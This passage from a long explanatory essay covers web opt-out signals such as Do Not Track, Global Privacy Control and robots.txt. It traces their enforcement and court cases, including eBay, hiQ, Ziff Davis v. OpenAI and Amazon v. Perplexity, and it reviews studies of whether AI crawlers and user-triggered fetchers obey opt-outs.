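A week after Microsoft's announcement, a new draft of the specification reportedly required users to turn the signal on themselves (Burt, 2012, *Microsoft’s Do Not Track Default in IE 10 May Break Rules*). In October the Alliance said that the default represented "browser-manufacturer choice", and that nobody would penalise its members for ignoring it (Next TV, *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*). Yahoo then announced that it would ignore the default signal too (destinationCRM, *Yahoo Will Ignore IE10's Default "Do Not Track" Setting*).

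The advertisers had a point, because `DNT: 1` looks the same whether or not the user chose it. Suppose 1,000 people use Internet Explorer 10 and 100 of them would have turned the setting on themselves. An advertising company that honours the signal loses data about those 100 if the setting is off by default, and about all 1,000 if it is on. If the company ignores the browser's signals to avoid this, it also overrides the 100 who would have chosen the setting.

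But the default can't have been the whole problem. Microsoft dropped it in 2015, and support for the signal didn't recover. Yahoo had stopped honouring Do Not Track from any browser in 2014, and Twitter, an early supporter, gave it up in 2017. The W3C closed the working group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to its notice (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. By then the setting had become a slight privacy risk, since a website can use an unusual combination of browser settings to recognise a visitor.

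There is no good measure of how many sites honoured Do Not Track, because a company could receive the signal and keep recording visits without any visible change to the page. The specification let sites report how they handled the signal, but it relied on them to report truthfully. California's law only required sites that tracked people to disclose how they responded to the signal (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*). A site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

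### Global Privacy Control: a similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way, but it has legal backing in California. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1` with each request. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to stop businesses selling or sharing their personal information, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to stop. This right is narrower than a ban on all tracking, since a shop can still keep records of its own customers.

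The first major case came in August 2022, when the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had let other companies track its customers in return for help with advertising, without telling the customers that this was a sale of their data. The Attorney General also alleged that Sephora had failed to process GPC requests and had not fixed the violations within the 30 days then allowed.

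Enforcement has become more frequent since 2025, and the table shows some of the cases. The amounts for 2025 and later come mainly from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, in *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The Disney figure is from Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

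| Date | Company | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

Most of these payments also covered other violations. FedEx, for example, had allegedly denied selling or sharing any personal information. In the Polaris case, the regulator saw a "Decline All" button trigger a Meta tracking tool (De La Torre, 2026, *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*).

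The threat of fines has not made compliance normal. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 sites with the signal on and read the codes that some sites use to record whether a visitor has opted out. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of these codes, 44% in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024 recorded the opt-out in every code they used. About two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used none of the codes, so the study could not measure their compliance. A recorded opt-out also doesn't prove that the data stopped flowing.

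The privacy company webXray audited websites' use of cookies in March 2026. It visited 7,587 sites popular in California, each with and without GPC, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026) reports that webXray found 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. CalMatters (2026) gives failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. According to the audit, Meta's tracking code did not check for the signal.

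Google replied that webXray had misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. Microsoft's objection has some merit, because the law restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies. WebXray also sells its tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, so it benefits from finding violations. But Google and Microsoft have even more at stake. A cookie set for advertising is at least a good reason to investigate further. The audit and the earlier study measured different things, so they can't show whether compliance improved between 2024 and 2026.

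### Why companies ignored the signals

Vague meaning explains some of the trouble with Do Not Track. It is a poor explanation for P3P, because a site that sends `HONK` has not misread the specification, and for ACAP, which search engines rejected without adopting a version of their own. Robots.txt had ambiguous rules for 28 years, yet the large search engines followed its main one.

The dispute over defaults was specific to Do Not Track, where it raised the cost of complying and gave advertisers a respectable reason to refuse. California has largely avoided the dispute. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires whoever provides the signal to make clear that it opts people out of the sale and sharing of their data. The text does not require users to switch the signal on, and some privacy-focused browsers, such as Brave, send it by default.

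Detecting violations made little difference when no regulator or browser maker acted on them. Do Not Track was easy to ignore because violations were hidden, but anyone could have checked whether Google was following a newspaper's ACAP terms by searching for an article. P3P's errors were also public, and researchers used a program to find thousands of them.

The only explanation that fits all three failures is that companies gained nothing by honouring the signals. Search engines that obeyed robots.txt kept their access to pages that sites wanted them to list, whereas an advertising company that obeyed Do Not Track only lost data. Arvind Narayanan, a privacy researcher who took part in the Do Not Track talks, made a similar argument, which Secure Privacy quotes. He thought the signal could have succeeded only if the industry would have been worse off without an agreement.

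California's law creates that kind of penalty, but it also settled what the signal means and gave regulators a reason to test websites, so the effect of the fines alone is unclear. The risk of a fine is still small. WebXray's 55% amounts to about 4,200 sites in its sample. Even if many of them had a good defence, the state has brought very few cases by comparison.

Some violations are probably accidents. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who spoke at the regulator's August 2026 hearing, explained that a page loads its parts one after another, so advertising code may start running before the software that manages visitors' privacy choices. GPC arrives with the browser's first request, so a site can avoid this problem if it checks the signal before loading the adverts.

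The regulator is now trying to make such failures easier to find. Its order against Hertz requires the company to test its opt-outs every quarter and to include the number of requests that came from signals in its published figures. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name GPC and require businesses to honour opt-out signals before they deploy tracking technology used to sell or share data. Another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

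## Courts and legislation

California gave Global Privacy Control legal force through regulations. No American law requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, but hosts have still tried to rely on it in court.

### How a request gains legal force

Suppose a shop disallows `/prices/` in its robots.txt file, and a rival's crawler copies the prices anyway. The file alone gives the shop no legal claim, but it can support one in several ways.

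| Role of the file | What the shop argues | Where a similar argument arose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what is reasonable | Responsible operators obey the file, so the rival acted in bad faith | Field v. Google |
| Notice | The rival knew that its crawler was unwelcome | eBay v. Bidder's Edge |
| Licence term | The shop allowed copying only on certain conditions | Field v. Google |
| Rule named in a law or official code | Operators have a legal duty to respect the file | The European Union |

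Hosts can also put a ban on bots in their terms of use and sue for breach of contract.

### eBay and 1.5% of its server load

Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let shoppers search many auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. According to the ruling in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (Whyte, 2000), eBay let Bidder's Edge crawl its site for 90 days in April 1999 while they negotiated a licence. The companies fell out because eBay wanted the crawler to visit only when a shopper ran a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in advance so that it could answer faster.

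The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped listing eBay's auctions at eBay's request. It resumed about two months later, after learning that other auction search sites were listing them. This was a commercial version of the cooperation problem from the 1990s guidelines, since one company's restraint only helped its rivals.

eBay blocked 169 network addresses, and Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by sending its requests through other people's machines. eBay then sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property. It had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally used its computers without permission and had caused damage by doing so.

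Bidder's Edge argued that it couldn't trespass on a public website. Judge Ronald Whyte wrote that eBay's servers were private property, open to the public on conditions, and that eBay explicitly told automated visitors to stay out. Because of that clear notice, it did not matter whether Bidder's Edge had accepted eBay's user agreement. The ruling also quotes a 1997 email in which the company's co-founder wrote that "well-behaved robots are still expected to check the robots.txt file".

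Damage was harder to show. The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53% of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge put it at no more than 1.11%. eBay could not link the crawler to any breakdown or lost customer. Whyte decided that using even a small part of the servers' capacity deprived eBay of that part, and that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge if he did nothing. One expert witness asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies did so. On the two sides' figures, their crawlers would together have made 33% to 61% as many requests as eBay was then receiving.

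In May 2000 Whyte banned Bidder's Edge from copying eBay's auction database with automated programs while the case continued. The companies settled before an appeals court ruled. The decision supports treating robots.txt as part of a host's notice to a crawler. It gives weaker support to the idea that ignoring the file is illegal in itself, because eBay had also phoned and written to Bidder's Edge and blocked its crawler.

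California's Supreme Court narrowed the theory three years later in Intel v. Hamidi. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and had evaded its attempts to block him. The emails didn't slow Intel's computers, but Intel complained about the time its staff spent on them. By four votes to three, the court held that the claim requires damage to a computer system or interference with how it works. The majority accepted that a crawler might overload a server, but rejected the idea that any unauthorised use of a server's capacity is enough.

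This left hosts with a remedy against the crawlers that overloaded servers in the 1990s, but not in most later disputes. A crawler that fetches one page every five minutes from a newspaper's closed archive may take something valuable while putting almost no load on the server.

### When silence counts as permission

Google's search results used to include "Cached" links, which opened Google's saved copies of web pages. Site owners could prevent these links from appearing with a `noarchive` META tag. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, published 51 of his works on a website with a robots.txt file that allowed all crawlers. He knew about the tag but did not use it. He then sued Google for copyright infringement and asked for $2.55 million, or $50,000 per work.

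A federal court ruled for Google in 2006. It found that Field had given Google an implied licence, because he knew what Google would do with his pages and how to stop it. In its fair use analysis, the court also treated Google's practice of following standard opt-outs as a sign of good faith.

Field v. Google therefore gives operators a legal reason to honour opt-outs, because this strengthens their defence against owners who never opted out. It also makes more work for owners, who have to find out which signals exist. But the court found that Field had set up the dispute to make money, so his case is a poor guide to what a court would decide about someone who had never heard of the tag.

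### hiQ and public pages

hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt file closed the site to crawlers it hadn't approved, and in 2017 the company sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop. The letter cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization".

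hiQ went to court first and won an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022. It reasoned that the phrase "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to a page that anyone can open without a password.

hiQ still lost the larger dispute. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts, a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages. It suggests that neither a robots.txt file nor a warning letter turns copying a public page into hacking, but that a contract can still bind an operator who has accepted it. Operators that never log in may not have accepted one. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's and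 Instagram's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out.

### Is robots.txt a lock?

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other websites, brought a claim against OpenAI under a different law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). According to Courthouse News, the company alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, became more active on some of its sites even though their robots.txt files excluded the crawler. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A password is such a measure, and Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was one too.

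Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim in December 2025. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025) quotes him comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. The law protects measures that require a visitor to do something to get in, such as enter a password. A crawler can fetch a disallowed page just by "impertinently disregarding the request", a phrase quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding* on Eric Goldman's blog. Stein added that ignoring an instruction is not circumvention.

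Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice, OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt and changes to how GPTBot treated it. The judge refused (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein, 2025). Evidence that respectable operators obey robots.txt may show that a violator behaved badly, but it can't turn a request into a technical control on access. Koster and colleagues had also taken the view in RFC 9309 that robots.txt doesn't control access.

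Stein let Ziff Davis continue with other claims, including contributory copyright infringement and the removal of copyright information, so the ruling does not mean that OpenAI was free to copy the articles. Ziff Davis now has to make its case against the copying without relying on the law on digital locks.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray, the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating a site. The requests to Amazon come from the user's own browser.

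Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had broken the CFAA and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant off Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if customers had allowed it into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

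The appeals judges read "whoever" in the CFAA as referring to a person or an organisation, and they considered the assistant a tool. Since Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's, they reasoned that the customer had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and they did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. A court might treat an agent differently if it contacted Amazon from its developer's servers or if it acted with less direction from its user. MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that scheduled its own work, would be a harder case than a browser assistant answering a shopper's request.

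In a footnote, the judges left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers. He worries that people could face legal trouble if they don't check for permission before visiting each website, but he sees why a court might respect a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

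Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request to stop the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed a revised complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision depended on how the assistant worked.

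That same weekend Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated terms they had accepted. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said that the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without Muse's cooperation, and did not need a court's permission to block it.

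### The European opt-out

In the European Union, an opt-out can decide whether copying is legal. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (using software to analyse large amounts of material). Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved their rights "in an appropriate manner". For works published online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example. Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes, and rights holders can't opt out of that.

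The directive does not name robots.txt or any other format. Its introductory notes mention both metadata and a website's terms and conditions, so lawyers have argued about whether an ordinary sentence is enough.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke brought the best-known test case. LAION, a non-profit AI research group, had downloaded one of his photos from a stock-photo agency while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The agency's website prohibited automated downloading, but the prohibition was written in ordinary language. Kneschke lost in the Regional Court of Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

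The two Hamburg courts agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception but disagreed about the opt-out. The lower court thought the agency's sentence was probably valid. According to Dentons, it read "machine-readable" as "machine-understandable", which would include text that software could process. The appeals court found the sentence did not meet the standard in 2021, when LAION copied the photo, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The table also includes a Dutch and a Danish ruling described in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, neither of which concerned AI training.

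| Court | Date | View of what counts as a valid opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Court of Hamburg | September 2024 | Ordinary language is probably enough if software can understand it |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | Any format, but automated systems must be able to find and process it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in a public web policy can be enough |
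| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg | December 2025 | Ordinary language was not enough in 2021 |

The appeals court's answer may not hold for copying done today. Current AI models can easily read a website's terms, so the same sentence might now pass the test it failed for copying done in 2021. Operators could then have to interpret the terms of every site they crawl, whereas a robots.txt file would give an answer in a format their crawlers can already read.

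### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to show compliance. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that the crawlers they use to gather training data will follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 describes it. They also promise to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.

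More than two dozen organisations had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, so it made no promise about robots.txt. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing is voluntary, but providers must respect opt-outs either way. Meta and xAI have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine providers under it from August 2026. A rule that Koster's mailing list agreed on in 1994, with nobody to enforce it, is now a recognised way for large companies to meet a legal duty. However, the signatories' promise covers only crawlers that collect training data, not agents like Comet's assistant that open a page because a user asked them to.

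### Does legal backing rescue a norm?

The best argument for legal backing is that it can protect cooperative operators from less scrupulous rivals. Bidder's Edge did what eBay asked until it saw that its competitors had not. A duty on every provider, like the one in the AI Act, reduces the competitive disadvantage of honouring an opt-out if regulators enforce it. Law can also constrain operators who don't need a host's goodwill.

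But legal consequences give people a reason to argue over a request they might otherwise have followed or ignored. Kneschke's dispute over one photo has now reached a third court. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) notes that the rights holder must prove that an opt-out was machine-readable at the time of copying. The opt-out file was supposed to take minutes to write, but a careful host now also needs dated records of it.

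Hosts may also use legal claims for more than protecting their servers. Whyte suspected that eBay sought an injunction partly to strengthen its position in the licence negotiations. Legal claims can also discourage agents from identifying themselves, because an agent that gives its true name provides evidence for a claim that it broke a site's terms. Perplexity already had a reason to avoid a distinctive user-agent string, since Amazon would have blocked it, and the risk of a lawsuit adds another.

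On balance, the cases suggest that it is better to write an established rule into law than to ask judges to enforce it under existing laws about trespass, hacking or digital locks. American courts have mostly resisted applying those laws this way since Hamidi. Search engines had commercial reasons to obey robots.txt, but the rulings give hosts little help against operators that lack them.

Naming robots.txt in an official code settles how a crawler should read the file, but the file still has the limits it had in the 1990s. A `Disallow` line does not distinguish between search and AI training, so a photographer who wants to allow search engines but not training has to exclude each AI crawler by name. Kneschke could not have done that, because the photo was on the stock agency's site and only the agency could edit its robots.txt file.

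## Do AI crawlers and agents obey robots.txt?

A host that wants to appear in search results but refuse AI training needs the crawlers for the two jobs to have separate names. The large AI companies now name them separately. They also run user-triggered fetchers, which fetch a page when a user's request to an AI product calls for it.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
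| Collect pages for AI training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Google-Extended | |
| List pages for search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Googlebot | PerplexityBot |
| Fetch a page for a user | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Google-Agent | Perplexity-User |

Site owners can use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to control whether some of Google's AI models may use a page. Googlebot fetches the page, since Google-Extended has no crawler of its own.

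The evidence on whether AI companies obey robots.txt is mixed, partly because their bots do different jobs. The best-known training crawlers stay out when a host bans them. Compliance among search crawlers varies by company. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity hold that their user-triggered fetchers don't have to follow the file, and Anthropic disagrees.

### Fewer visitors in return

Search engines obeyed robots.txt largely because sites gave them pages and got visitors in return. An AI product can use a page to answer the question itself, so the reader may never visit the site. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. It also reports that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which delivers and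 protects traffic for many websites.

Cloudflare publishes a crawl-to-referral ratio for each AI platform, which is the number of pages a company's bots fetch for every visit its products send to websites. If the bots fetch 10,000 of a newspaper's pages and the products send it five visitors, the ratio is 2,000 to 1. Chen and colleagues write that AI platforms request far more pages than they send visits.

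The ratio can overstate the imbalance, because a visitor who follows a link from a phone app may arrive without any sign of where they came from. It can also understate how much a company uses a page, because a single fetch can serve many readers. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the company behind the chatbot Grok) answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another.

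Search crawlers still offer site owners a place in search results. OpenAI says that sites that opt out of OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as navigational links. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) summarises research by Zhao and Berman, who found that large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers had less traffic than those that didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that blocking reduced their traffic.

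Training crawlers offer websites much less in return for access than search crawlers do. OpenAI treats its crawler settings as independent, so a newspaper can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. The exchange of access for traffic that led search engines to obey robots.txt therefore gives OpenAI little reason to obey a ban on GPTBot, and gives websites little reason to allow the crawler.

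### How many sites refuse

Websites quickly began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 websites whose text appears in popular AI training datasets. According to *terms.txt* (2026), they found that these restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but a year later covered more than 5% of the text in those datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

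Later counts depend heavily on which sites the researchers chose. The table draws on Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao's *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2026), Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025), specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, and Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues' *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

| Sites | Date | What their robots.txt files do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
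| Reputable news sites | September 2023 | Ban at least one AI crawler | 23% |
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | Ban at least one AI crawler | Nearly 60% |
| 1,000 most popular sites | July 2025 | Include a rule for GPTBot | Almost 21% |
| 668,523 sites | 2026 | Include rules for AI crawlers | 13% |
| 569 startup companies' sites | October 2026 | Name at least one AI crawler | 17.9% |
| The same 569 sites | October 2026 | Block a training crawler | 3.2% |
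| The same 569 sites | October 2026 | Block an AI search crawler | 0.5% |

A startup has little to protect because its website mostly advertises the company, whereas news publishers sell their text. Mehri and colleagues run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, so the finding that startups welcome AI search suits them. But they settled on their method before collecting the main data, and anyone can read the same public files.

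Some robots.txt rules that name an AI crawler allow it rather than block it. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare figures showing that site owners both disallow and explicitly allow GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler. Some popular sites have also removed their bans. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) think this is probably because the sites signed licensing deals.

The bans also change what crawlers that obey robots.txt collect. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study banned an AI crawler, so a company that follows every robots.txt file loses much more reputable journalism than misinformation.

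Many people who would like to refuse AI crawlers don't know how. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it, although most did not trust AI companies to respect it. Some also couldn't edit the file because their hosting service controlled it. Koster ran into the same problem on shared servers in 1996.

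### Training and search crawlers under test

The largest experiment comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of logs from 36 websites and recognised 130 bots by the names they gave. They varied the rules on only one busy site, where they posted three increasingly strict files for two weeks each:

1. Wait 30 seconds between requests.
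2. Fetch pages from one directory only.
3. Stay out of the whole site.

They exempted eight bots, including Googlebot, from the two stricter files. For each rule, they scored every bot from 0 to 1 on the share of its activity that complied. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant, so a bot that read the file once and then fetched nine pages scored 0.1.

The average score fell from 0.618 for the delay to 0.314 for the single directory and 0.261 for the ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The scores follow that pattern, but they don't show that operators read a strict rule and decided to ignore it, because a bot is much more likely to comply with the delay by accident than with the ban. Many bots had been leaving 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and a bot that made a single request automatically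 scored 1 for the delay.

The averages also combine very different programs. They include general download tools and headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are popular with scrapers. Under the ban, headless browsers scored 0.011. The AI companies' own bots ranged from perfect to almost zero:

| Bot | Job | 30-second delay | One directory | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
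| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Fetching for users | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues ran a separate test on their own sites and got similar results for the best-known crawlers. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and Meta's training crawler obeyed robots.txt, and so did Common Crawl's crawler, which collects web pages that many AI developers use, but Bytespider did not. The researchers could judge only eight of the 24 AI user agents on their list, mostly because the others never visited.

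The two studies got different results for Applebot, which obeyed in Liu's test but scored 0.04 under Kim's ban. A policy Apple had announced years earlier probably explains the difference. If a site's robots.txt names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot, and Kim's file gave Googlebot free access. This policy breaks the RFC 9309 standard, under which Applebot should have obeyed the ban in the `*` group.

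GPTBot's low score for the single directory is harder to explain, given that it obeyed the full ban two weeks later. It may have used an old copy of robots.txt for part of the time. ClaudeBot left at least 30 seconds between fewer than half of its requests, and the delay rule made no significant difference to its behaviour. Anthropic now says it supports `Crawl-delay` and respects it "where appropriate".

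In each of the two stricter phases, 15 of 47 bots did not request robots.txt. These included the programs that make link previews for Skype and Slack, which fetch a page when someone posts its address in a chat.

Kim and colleagues also report that AI search crawlers and AI assistants were the slowest to reread robots.txt. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of the bots in either group requested it at least once in every seven-day period. But this measure doesn't seem to account for weeks when a bot didn't visit and so had no reason to check.

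### Fetchers that stopped reading the file

ChatGPT-User obeyed the full ban in Kim's experiment and also obeyed robots.txt in Liu's. At the time, OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt to all three of its main bots. In December 2025 the company rewrote that passage to cover only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the action.

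PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* reports that Google divides its bots into three groups. Common crawlers always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically, and special-case crawlers may have other arrangements. Google says the bots in the third group, user-triggered fetchers, "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. In March 2026, it added Google-Agent, which browses and carries out tasks for users, to this third group.

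Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested such fetchers by putting pages on two of their own websites and asking AI services questions about those pages. Every web address contained a tag for the service they were asking, so they could recognise its requests even if it gave a false name. The table compares their results with the companies' policies. Perplexity's position comes from Search Engine Journal.

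| Company | Stated policy for user-triggered fetches | Did the fetcher request robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Follows robots.txt | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | Rules "may not apply" | No |
| xAI | None stated | None that researchers could attribute to it |
| Google | Generally ignores robots.txt | Not part of this test |
| Perplexity | Generally ignores robots.txt | Not part of this test |

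Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so no fetcher could have violated the file's rules. OpenAI could have checked a copy of the file saved by another of its bots, though nothing in its policy suggests that it did. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT-User stopped checking robots.txt after OpenAI changed its rules for that bot, but no study has tested the same sites before and after the change.

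The fetchers also differed in how much load they created. OpenAI's and Anthropic's typically sent one request per question, and xAI's sent six. The researchers also served a redirect that never ended, like the black holes that trapped crawlers in the 1990s. OpenAI's fetcher followed it once, Anthropic's followed it nine times, and xAI's made between 57 and 77 requests.

These policies affect any figure for how often AI bots "bypass" robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's stated policy. Suppose a newspaper disallows all AI bots and receives 1,000 requests from them, 900 from user-triggered fetchers and 100 from training crawlers. TollBit would count 1,000 bypasses, but by OpenAI's reasoning, at most 100 of them broke a rule. TollBit's count measures how many unwanted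 requests a publisher received, but it can't show whether companies are breaking their promises. A high count also helps TollBit sell its product.

### Is a fetch for a user crawling?

RFC 9309 addresses crawlers, which it describes as automatic clients, and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers, so it doesn't settle whether robots.txt applies to those fetches. OpenAI relies on the distinction between the two. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI writes that its crawlers respect robots.txt and will stop immediately if a site disallows them. That statement is consistent with its policy on ChatGPT-User only if ChatGPT-User isn't a crawler.

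The best argument for the exemption is that the user could have opened the page in a browser, and browsers don't check robots.txt. People already use other programs to open pages for them. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers includes one that reads pages aloud and another that collects news feeds. A host may also have written a `Disallow` line for another reason, such as keeping duplicate pages out of search results, and may be happy for people to read those pages. A host may even prefer fetching on demand, as eBay did in its talks with Bidder's Edge.

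The argument that a host meant its rules for search engines is much weaker when the host has named the fetcher. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied disallowed the fetcher ChatGPT-User. Some may have copied a ready-made list of AI bots, but a rule that names ChatGPT-User can't have been meant for search engines.

The comparison with a browser also becomes less convincing once the fetcher has the page. A newspaper's reader sees its advertisements and may subscribe, while someone using an AI assistant may see only the answer. The services that Chen and colleagues tested kept copies of pages for other customers, which is part of a search engine's job rather than a browser's. OpenAI fetched a page again after about 30 minutes, but Anthropic and xAI could keep answering from an outdated copy for a day or more.

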